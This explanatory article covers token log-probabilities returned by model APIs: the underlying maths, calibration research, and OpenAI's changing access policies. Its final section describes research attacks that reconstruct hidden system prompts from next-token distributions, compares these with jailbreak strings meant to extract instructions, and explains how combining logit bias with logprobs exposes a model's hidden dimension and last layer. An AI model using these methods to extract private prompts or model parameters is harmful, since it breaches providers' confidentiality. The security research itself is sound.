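# Access to token log-probabilities through commercial model APIs

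## What a log-probability is and what a provider can return

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Researchers use logprobs to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer, and developers use them to decide which answers a person should check.

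Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read all of its log-probabilities. The owner of a closed model does not publish its weights, so users send requests to the provider's application programming interface (API) and see only what the provider returns, which may be some of the log-probabilities or only the text. The provider's policy therefore limits what outsiders can learn about the model's uncertainty. Even when the provider returns log-probabilities, they do not measure the chance that an answer is true.

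### From hidden vector to sampled token

At each position in a text, the model's internal computation ends in a long list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of this vector is the model's hidden dimension. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, set out the steps that follow. The model normalises the hidden vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

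z = W h

The result z holds one raw score, or logit, per token. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

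*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's Gemini models on its Vertex AI service, gives an example in which the model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The model outputs "Neutral" with a log-probability of -0.0214. The alternatives listed are "Positive" at -4.8219 and "Negative" at -5.6293. Raising e to each of these powers gives probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, so "Neutral" was about 120 times as likely as "Positive". The three probabilities add up to roughly 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 presumably belongs to tokens outside the list.

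The model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while other methods draw at random according to the probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists several settings that alter the draw. Temperature, which runs from 0 to 2, divides the logits before the softmax, so high values flatten the distribution and low values sharpen it. At a temperature of 2, and ignoring all other tokens, the three restaurant labels would have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05. Top_p restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability. Logit bias adds a number between -100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user names. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

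Because of these settings, a returned log-probability may not describe the distribution that the sampler used. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, takes log-probabilities from the raw output before any temperature scaling, according to an answer in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, a thread on the program's user forum. In the restaurant example, such a system would still return a value corresponding to a probability of 0.979 at a temperature of 2, although the sampler would choose "Neutral" only about 87% of the time.

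### The scores that use these numbers

A single token is rarely a whole answer. The simplest way to score a longer one is its sequence log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt x and the tokens before it:

log p(s | x) = Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x)

Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and the sequence log-probability is -1.02. Since every further token multiplies in another number below 1, long answers score worse than short ones even when nothing about them is more doubtful. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the N tokens before it undoes the logarithm:

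perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, x))

For the three-token answer this gives 1.41, as if the model had been choosing evenly among 1.41 tokens at each step. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that dividing by length means assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

Both scores concern one answer. Predictive entropy concerns all the answers the model might have given. It is the average surprise over them, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

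PE(x) = −Σ p(s | x) ln p(s | x), summing over possible answers s

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate entropy with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. For real text, nobody can list every possible answer, so one estimates the entropy by sampling answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities. The estimate is noisy because rare answers with very low log-probabilities dominate the average.

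Now replace "Rome" with "It's Paris" and keep the probabilities. The entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives the same answer nine times out of ten. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all answers that share a meaning c before it computes the entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the sum of p(s | x) over the answers s in c

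The second version of the Paris example then scores 0.33. A smaller model forms the groups by checking whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to test this step and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

One more score uses log-probabilities in a different way, by asking the model about its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, first had a model answer a question. They then showed it the question and the proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of the first option:

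P(True) = p("(A)" | question, proposed answer, the two options)

Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. They improved when the prompt contained examples. On short-answer tasks, they also improved when the model could see several of its other attempts at the same question.

### How to judge a score

Researchers test a score by checking it against answers they can mark right or wrong. The two most common measures assess different things. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two are right.

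AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Here six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

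Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The gap is 0.1 in the first group (0.9 minus 0.8) and 0.2 in the second (0.6 minus 0.4), so the average is 0.15. With real data the confidences vary continuously, so Kadavath and colleagues sort them into ten bins of equal size and compare confidence with the share correct in each bin.

Halving every confidence in the example doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays at 0.71, but the calibration error rises to 0.225. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, which is the overall share of right answers, the calibration error falls to zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Liang and colleagues also point out that such a score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad.

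Of the 159 papers in that survey, 146 test whether a score predicts correctness, and 81 of these report only ranking measures such as AUROC. Perplexity and entropy do not run from 0 to 1, so ranking is the natural test for them. A high AUROC is a good reason to send the lowest-ranked answers to a human reviewer, but it does not show that an answer with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right.

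Semantic entropy did well by this measure in its first tests. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten answers, which requires no answer probabilities, reached 0.79 and 0.66. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. Still, the small gap on trivia is an early hint that much of this performance is possible from the text alone.

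### A token's probability is not the probability of truth

Dong's guide describes log-probabilities as a direct measure of the model's confidence and suggests accepting a label only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90%. That can be a sensible filter, but the 0.979 in the restaurant example is only the probability that the model writes "Neutral". The label may still be wrong, since the diner doubts that they like the place and many readers would call the sentence mildly negative.

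The probability a model assigns to an answer can be higher or lower than the probability that the answer is correct. A model may assign a low probability to a correct answer because it splits the probability among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", an example from Kadavath and colleagues. It may also assign a high probability to a wrong answer because it has learned something false and repeats it every time. A token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. After "George", a probability close to 1 for "Washington" shows mainly that the name usually continues that way. In models that reason before they answer, the log-probabilities of the visible answer also depend on reasoning the user may never see.

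Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes a raw language model into an assistant, also distorts the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model trained this way looked badly calibrated, since the training pushes a model towards the responses that earn the most reward. Recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations, but the researchers warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't correct.

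Token probabilities can be well calibrated under favourable conditions. When Kadavath and colleagues gave their largest raw models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability of each letter closely matched how often that option was correct. Each option was a single token, so its probability could not be split among paraphrases. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

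### Levels of access

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, divides them into "white-box" methods, which need logits, internal layers or the model itself, and "black-box" methods, which need only the generated text. This division is too coarse for commercial APIs, because perplexity, semantic entropy and P(True) are all classed as white-box even though none of them needs access to the model's internals. Liang and colleagues use a third term, "gray-box", for methods that use only token probabilities. Within that class, it matters which probabilities a provider returns.

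| What comes back | What a user can compute |
|---|---|
| Full distribution: a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position | Every score above, and the exact entropy of each next token |
| Top-k: the k most likely tokens at each position | Sequence log-probability and perplexity; predictive and semantic entropy from repeated samples; P(True) if both options are among the k; the gap between first and second choice |
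| The sampled token only | Sequence log-probability and perplexity; predictive and semantic entropy from repeated samples; P(True) only in part |
| Text only | Semantic entropy from counts of repeated answers; similarity between answers; a confidence that the model states in words |

People who run a model themselves can usually get log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. vLLM returns at most 20 per position by default, but the operator can raise the limit to the size of the vocabulary, according to *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on its forum. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of values returned.

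Commercial providers that offer top-k access return at most 20 tokens per position. OpenAI accepts any number from 0 to 20, and Google from 1 to 20. Without the rest of the vocabulary, a user can only estimate the entropy of the next token. Both companies also let a user request log-probabilities for the sampled tokens alone. This third level of access is enough to compute perplexity, which requires only a sum over those tokens. However, when a sampled token is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI's API returns the placeholder -9999.0, and a single such value makes the sum unusable. Sampled-token values are less adequate for P(True), because the user gets it directly only if the model picks "(A)". If the model picks "(B)", the user learns only that P(True) is at most one minus the probability of "(B)".

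At the last level, the user can sample many answers and count how often each meaning occurs. Liang and colleagues list this version of semantic entropy as a black-box method. The original version weights each meaning by its probability, so it needs at least the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

### Log-probabilities of the prompt

A model computes a probability distribution at every position of the prompt as well as for each token it generates, but access to the prompt values is a separate permission. OpenAI's setting covers output tokens only. Software for self-run models usually has a separate option for the prompt. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents one option for the logits of the prompt and another for those of the generated text, and FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes prompt values as an extension to the standard OpenAI parameters.

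Prompt values let a user measure the probability a model assigns to any text they supply, whereas output values alone cover only text the model generates. An answer in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, also on the vLLM forum, lists the main uses: computing the perplexity of a given text, scoring a completion, and comparing the options of a multiple-choice question without generating anything. Prompt values can also cover tokens far outside a top-20 list. In FuriosaAI's sample output, the prompt token "system" had a log-probability of -11.96, or about six in a million, and ranked 8,063rd among the candidates for its position.

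## 2020 to 2023: log-probabilities by default, then chat models without them

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and opened an API to it the same year. Users sent text to the API, and the model continued it. Any user could also request log-probabilities for the continuation. An echo setting made the API repeat the user's text before the continuation, and the log-probabilities then covered both.

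### What the completions API returned

For each position, the API returned the log-probability of the token in the text and a short list of the most likely tokens. OpenAI's reference for this service limits the list to five, but the sampled token always gets a value too, so a position can have six. This is probably why *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (2022), a study of how a minimum wage affects fairness judgments by people and GPT-3, describes OpenAI's web interface as showing the top five or six probabilities. Together these usually made up 80 to 100% of the total. The limit was still five in November 2023, when *Language Model Inversion* described what a well-known provider returned. For a time, OpenAI's documentation invited users who needed more than five to write in and explain why.

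With echo, users could submit a finished sentence, set the number of new tokens to zero, and receive a log-probability for each token in the sentence. To compare "The capital of France is Paris" with the same sentence ending in "Lyon", they could send both and compare the values for the last word. The limit of five did not apply to these values.

### Answer probabilities against stated confidence

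Early research on GPT-3's calibration treated the log-probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that this confidence was fairly poorly calibrated on a broad set of exam questions, whether or not the prompt contained examples. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, argued that the measure was part of the problem because it applies to the wording of a claim rather than the claim itself. They trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer and compared that with the log-probabilities.

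Their test, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic question, and a program generates the questions and answers. GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic differ from a person's, so the model could not do well by imitating how confident people sound. For each sub-task, such as addition with a given number of digits, the researchers collected GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and worked out the share it got right. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, they trained it to give "44%" as its confidence for every question in that sub-task. These labels are rough, because an easy question like 10 × 10 gets the same low confidence as harder multiplications in the same sub-task.

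The researchers trained the model mostly on addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on Multiply-divide questions, which have one correct answer, and Multi-answer questions, which have many ("Name any prime number below 208"). GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on Multi-answer, so a well-calibrated model had to be much more confident on Multi-answer.

Lin and colleagues report calibration error and mean squared error, the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The last row shows the results of giving every answer the same confidence, the value that did best on the training set.

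| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated as one of five words, after training | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Log-probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
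| Log-probability of "True" after the answer, after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence did clearly better than the log-probability measures on Multi-answer but worse on Multiply-divide, where it did no better than a constant. The answer's log-probability did badly on Multi-answer partly because a model that knows forty primes divides its probability among them, so each answer looks doubtful although all are correct. That can't fully explain the result, because the log-probability of "True" doesn't have this weakness and did about as badly. Lin and colleagues attributed its failure to overfitting, saying the model had learned the low confidence that suited the harder training questions.

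The comparison also favours stated confidence in one respect, since the model was trained on thousands of examples to produce it, while the answer log-probability came straight from the API. Training on Multiply-divide instead raised the squared error of the stated numbers on Multi-answer to 0.363, barely better than the 0.374 of the untrained log-probability.

Lin and colleagues found only a modest correlation between how well the two scores did across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks, which is evidence against the model having merely learned to put its log-probabilities into words. They also tried predicting correctness from surface features such as the number of digits and the operator. These predictions were less accurate than the trained model's, though on Multi-answer the squared errors were close, at 0.297 for surface features and 0.290 for confidence in words.

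In a further experiment they skipped the training and put up to 50 worked examples in the prompt. The stated confidence was poor at first, improved from about 25 examples, and at 50 was close to that of the trained model. They calculated it by averaging the values of the five most likely tokens, weighted by probability. For example, if "High" stands for 70% and "Medium" for 50%, and the model gives each a probability of one half, the result is 60%. The method therefore needed the API's list of the five most likely tokens, even though it asked for confidence in words.

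### March 2023: text only

In March 2023 OpenAI launched an API for chat models, starting with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The API returned text but no log-probabilities. The older completion models still returned them, so researchers could keep using log-probabilities to study GPT-3, but not the chat models that most people were beginning to use.

GPT-4 followed in the same month. OpenAI's technical report on it plotted two calibration curves from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model's calibration error rose from 0.007 before the final training that made it an assistant to 0.074 afterwards. OpenAI sold access only to the finished assistant, without log-probabilities, so ordinary customers could not reproduce either curve.

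Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had better access. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), they recorded the probability of the chosen option on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it assigned an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. This suggests that GPT-4's probabilities were still useful on such questions, but the researchers had a privileged connection to OpenAI and tested only multiple-choice questions.

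Outsiders could test the general claim on open models, and their results agree with OpenAI's. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The raw model and a version trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version was significantly miscalibrated after also going through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. Further training seems to reverse the damage, though only someone who can train the model can use this remedy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 after DPO and 0.024 after further training designed to correct it.

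### SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with other samples

Two methods from the spring of 2023 were responses to the lack of log-probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model asked the same thing again will repeat facts it has learned, while details it invents will vary. The method takes a passage the model wrote, draws 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, and scores each sentence of the original by how well the new passages support it.

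Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring support. In the most successful, a chat model classifies each of the 20 new passages as supporting the sentence ("Yes", scored 0) or not ("No", scored 1), and the sentence's score is the average. A method that needs less computation uses a small model trained to detect contradictions. The method that needs the least only counts words, and treats a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that is rare in the passages.

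For the test, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, nearly all about individual people. Human annotators judged that 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences had major inaccuracies, 33.1% had minor ones and 27.0% were accurate. This version still returned log-probabilities, so the researchers could compare their method with the probability-based scores it was meant to replace.

They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of sentences in that class that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the class's share of all sentences, here 0.730 for inaccurate and 0.270 for accurate sentences. The last column shows the correlation with human judgments of whole passages.

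| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3: average negative log-probability | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3: least likely token | 0.875 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| GPT-3: average entropy of the top five tokens | 0.807 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Another model's entropy (LLaMA, 30 billion parameters) | 0.808 | 0.430 | 0.338 |
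| SelfCheckGPT: rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| SelfCheckGPT: contradiction model | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| SelfCheckGPT: chat model as judge | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

The log-probabilities were informative, but repeated sampling did better. An open model's probabilities were a poor substitute, presumably because another model assigns high probability to different wordings. Sampling also did better on the harder task of finding major inaccuracies in passages that were not entirely made up. On that task, the chat-model judge reached 0.532, while the best GPT-3 score was 0.389.

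SelfCheckGPT used more computation than the log-probability scores, which came from a single passage. It required 20 more passages and a second model to check each sentence against each sample, or about 38,000 judgments for the full test. Four samples gave most of the benefit, however, with a correlation of 0.765 against 0.783 for twenty. For LLaMA, where the researchers could see the whole distribution, entropy beat the plain token probability, but for GPT-3 it did worse. Manakul and colleagues suspect that the top five tokens returned by the API are too few to compute a useful entropy. Their experiment therefore shows that sampling could beat the log-probabilities OpenAI was returning in early 2023, but not necessarily log-probabilities in general.

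### Asking an assistant for its confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes less computation than sampling many answers, but Lin and colleagues had needed training or many examples to make this work. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that assistants trained on human feedback could often do it without either. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions about common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

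In the simplest version, the researchers prompt the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. In others, the model lists two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers take the one with the highest probability. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Tian and colleagues also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. They used a GPT model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

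The researchers wanted to compare a model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its answer. Closed models no longer returned this probability, so the researchers asked each question ten times and instead used the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer. The table lists the calibration error for this share first, then for stated confidence with one guess, then for stated confidence with four guesses.

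| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

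With four guesses, stated confidence had the lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than half. With one guess the gains were smaller, and on SciQ both Claude models' stated confidence had higher error than confidence estimated from their own samples. Letting the model reason step by step before answering did not help. Every method in the table had large errors on TruthfulQA, so a model that has learned a misconception tends to be confident in it by any of these measures.

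Better calibration did not always mean better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by how accuracy changes when only the more confident answers are kept, with a best possible score of 1. For Claude 1 on trivia, confidence estimated from samples scored 0.915, while confidence stated with a single guess scored 0.839. For GPT-4 the scores were closer, at 0.950 and 0.937. In both cases, stated confidence would have been no better than sampling for picking out doubtful answers to check.

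The study had no access to log-probabilities for the closed models, so it used the share of ten samples that gave each answer. One of its figures still labels this baseline as log-probabilities, and people often cite the study as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than log-probabilities. The estimate moves in steps of 0.1 and depends on the sampling settings. The study kept each provider's defaults, which for Claude meant a top_p of 0.7. Such a setting tends to make the common answer look more certain than the model's full distribution would. The crude estimate is probably not the main cause of the calibration gap, since doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference. But no outsider had yet compared stated confidence directly with log-probabilities on GPT-4.

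Providers have since replaced all of these models, and the good figures don't necessarily apply to newer ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) lists errors between 0.27 and 0.62 for the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on some text-rating tasks, before any correction.

### The return of log-probabilities, and what stayed away

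OpenAI's chat API began returning log-probabilities in the last weeks of 2023. On 15 December, az-2os (2023) filed a bug report, *client.chat.completions.create() not taking logprobs and top_logprobs as arguments*, noting that direct web requests already returned them but OpenAI's Python library rejected the setting. OpenAI soon fixed the library, but customers with fine-tuned models kept getting errors. One wrote on 31 December that his company used log-probabilities to decide whether to accept a model's output. OpenAI was due to retire his company's old completion models on 4 January 2024, and the chat models meant to replace them did not return log-probabilities. An OpenAI engineer enabled the feature for those chat models on 2 January.

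The limit was again five alternatives per position in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide dated 20 December. By May 2024 it had risen to 20 for chat models, according to *MacBehaviour* (2024), a paper on a software package for running psychology-style experiments on language models. The completions API stayed at five. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without log-probabilities in September 2026, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026).

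OpenAI did not bring back log-probabilities for the prompt. Developers had noticed in October 2023 that it no longer returned them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, its newer completion model, and offered them only on its untuned base models. The chat API never had an echo setting. Asking a chat model to continue a text is not a good replacement, as an example in OpenAI's guide shows. The prompt asks the model to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV show". The model gives "is" and "My" a probability of 49% each, because it may start its reply by repeating the sentence. The 49% for "is" is therefore the chance that the reply begins with that word, not that the word comes next in the sentence.

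Researchers also lost a simple way to score answers of their own choosing. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested whether models could judge statements about what one person thinks another believes. The measure was the probability of "true" and words like it against "false" and words like it. Google's scoring API for its PaLM models accepted up to four candidate answers at a time and returned a log-probability for each. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers had to add a logit bias of 100 to every candidate, which pushed all of them to the top of the list. The bias cancels when one compares two candidates:

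p(true) / p(false) = exp(z_true + 100) / exp(z_false + 100) = exp(z_true − z_false)

The ratio is the same as in the unaltered model. The trick recovered part of what echo used to provide, at least for one-token answers. It worked only while OpenAI added the bias before computing the log-probabilities it returned. OpenAI stopped doing this in March 2024, after researchers showed that combining the bias with log-probabilities could help steal part of a model.

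## November 2023 to March 2024: what log-probabilities revealed, and the restrictions that followed

Between November 2023 and March 2024, researchers showed that they could use next-token probabilities to recover information that providers meant to keep private. A group at Cornell University recovered hidden prompts. Two other groups measured the hidden dimension of OpenAI's models, and one of them also copied the last layer of some older models. OpenAI and Google responded by limiting how customers could combine log-probabilities with logit bias.

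### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many products place a hidden prompt, such as the company's instructions to the model, before the user's text. *Language Model Inversion* describes an attempt to reconstruct such a prompt from the model's next-token probabilities.

The Cornell researchers first checked whether the probabilities hold enough information. They took 100 texts from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's distributions for the two versions at growing distances from the change. The difference faded with distance among the likely tokens, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the stored numbers still showed differences. An early word can affect the probabilities of very unlikely tokens long after it has stopped affecting what the model writes.

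To turn these traces back into text, the researchers trained a second model, T5-base, on pairs of a prompt and the distribution it produced. The prompts came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions. The distributions came from Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each one was a list of 32,000 numbers. The researchers took the logarithms, cut the list into 42 pieces, and fed the pieces to T5 as if they were words. T5 then generated a prediction of the prompt.

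The table compares this inverter with other ways of recovering the prompt. Overlap is a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens the guessed prompt shares with the real one. A jailbreak string is text meant to make the model output its instructions.

| Method | Raw model: exact | Raw model: overlap | Chat model: exact | Chat model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter, from the full distribution | 26.6% | 77.8 | 23.4% | 75.8 |
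| Inverter, from the model's text | – | – | 0% | 65.1 |
| Jailbreak strings, best of 20 | 36.5% | 68.4 | 0% | 32.9 |
| Jailbreak strings, average | 5.4% | 21.3 | 0% | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, shown examples of likely tokens | 0% | 18.5 | 0% | 25.4 |

On the raw model, the best jailbreak string recovered more prompts exactly than the inverter did, though the researchers picked that string after seeing the test results. On the chat model, which is the kind companies sell, no string recovered any prompt exactly, so the inverter's advantage was greatest there.

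The inverter often got names wrong. Given a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize, it produced a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. It also did worse on prompts unlike those in its training set. For the chat model, exact recovery fell to 8.2% on coding prompts and 6.6% on a set of assistant conversations. When the researchers applied the inverter to larger Llama-2 chat models without retraining it, the overlap fell from 75.8 to about 43. An attacker would do best to collect training pairs from the target model itself, which takes many requests.

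The inverter also needed nearly all of the distribution. Its reconstructions were poor when the researchers removed a large part of the distribution, so five log-probabilities per position would not have been enough. But the same APIs accepted a logit bias, and the researchers showed on their own copy of Llama-2 that a user can recover the missing probabilities with it, even if the API returns only text.

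Later research has strengthened the case that probabilities expose prompts. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the distributions from several generated tokens instead of one. Their exact recovery rates were 2 to 3.5 times those of earlier methods, and in one case the rate rose from 17% to 60%. This method also starts from full distributions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports a test limited to what an ordinary API returns. Simple classifiers given a model's 20 highest logits could predict many attributes of the input that the prompt had not asked about. They did better than chance with as few as 100 data points, though predicting attributes is far from recovering a prompt word for word.

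### Why the outputs reveal a model's hidden dimension

Two papers published in March 2024 use the last step of the model's computation, z = W h, to learn about the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* is one of them, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities. The argument depends on z having far more entries than h. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so z has about 100,000 entries, while the hidden vector h of a large model has only a few thousand. The model produces every z by multiplying some h by the same matrix W, which limits the vectors z can be.

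Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three different prompts lead to three hidden vectors:

| Hidden vector h | Logits z = W h |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |

The last logit vector is twice the first plus the second. Likewise, any hidden vector (a, b) gives a times the first logit vector plus b times the second. The rank of a collection of vectors is the largest number that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it stays at two however many prompts one tries. Someone who sees only the logits can therefore find the hidden dimension by collecting vectors until the rank stops rising.

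With thousands of vectors, a computer can find the rank by singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and calculates the strength of each, called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the three logit vectors above, the singular values are 4.24, 1.73 and 0, so the rank is 2.

APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, which changes the count slightly. To turn a logit vector into log-probabilities, the model subtracts one constant from all its entries:

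log pᵢ = zᵢ − c, where c = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The constant differs from prompt to prompt, and in the example it is 2.21, 1.92 and 3.49. Twice the first constant plus the second is about 6.3, not 3.49, so the last vector is no longer a combination of the other two and the rank is three. The constants can raise the rank by at most one, because they all add multiples of the same vector, (1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting each vector's average from its entries removes the constant, which brings the rank in the example back to two.

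Real models round their numbers, so the surplus singular values are very small instead of zero, and one estimates the hidden dimension by counting the values before the sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. For five of them, the estimate differed from the true hidden dimension by at most one, including for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and a hidden dimension of 8,192. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, for which they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768. Higher-precision arithmetic showed that the model used all 768, but about a dozen of them so weakly that rounding hid them.

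The same decomposition yields a version of W itself, though not the exact matrix. Suppose one doubles the first column of W and halves the first entry of every hidden vector. All the logits stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix G,

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so the outputs cannot distinguish W from W G. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. What their method recovers is W up to such a transformation.

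### What the researchers took from OpenAI's models

No commercial API returned complete logit vectors. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's chat API returned at most five log-probabilities per position, but it also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias moved any chosen token into the returned list, and users could then subtract the known bias. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the relative logits of all tokens, which was enough for the rank argument.

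Carlini and colleagues note that log-probabilities for the prompt could have made the attack cheaper, because one request would have covered many positions. OpenAI had stopped returning prompt log-probabilities for its newer models before the team reported the attack, so the report cannot have been the reason.

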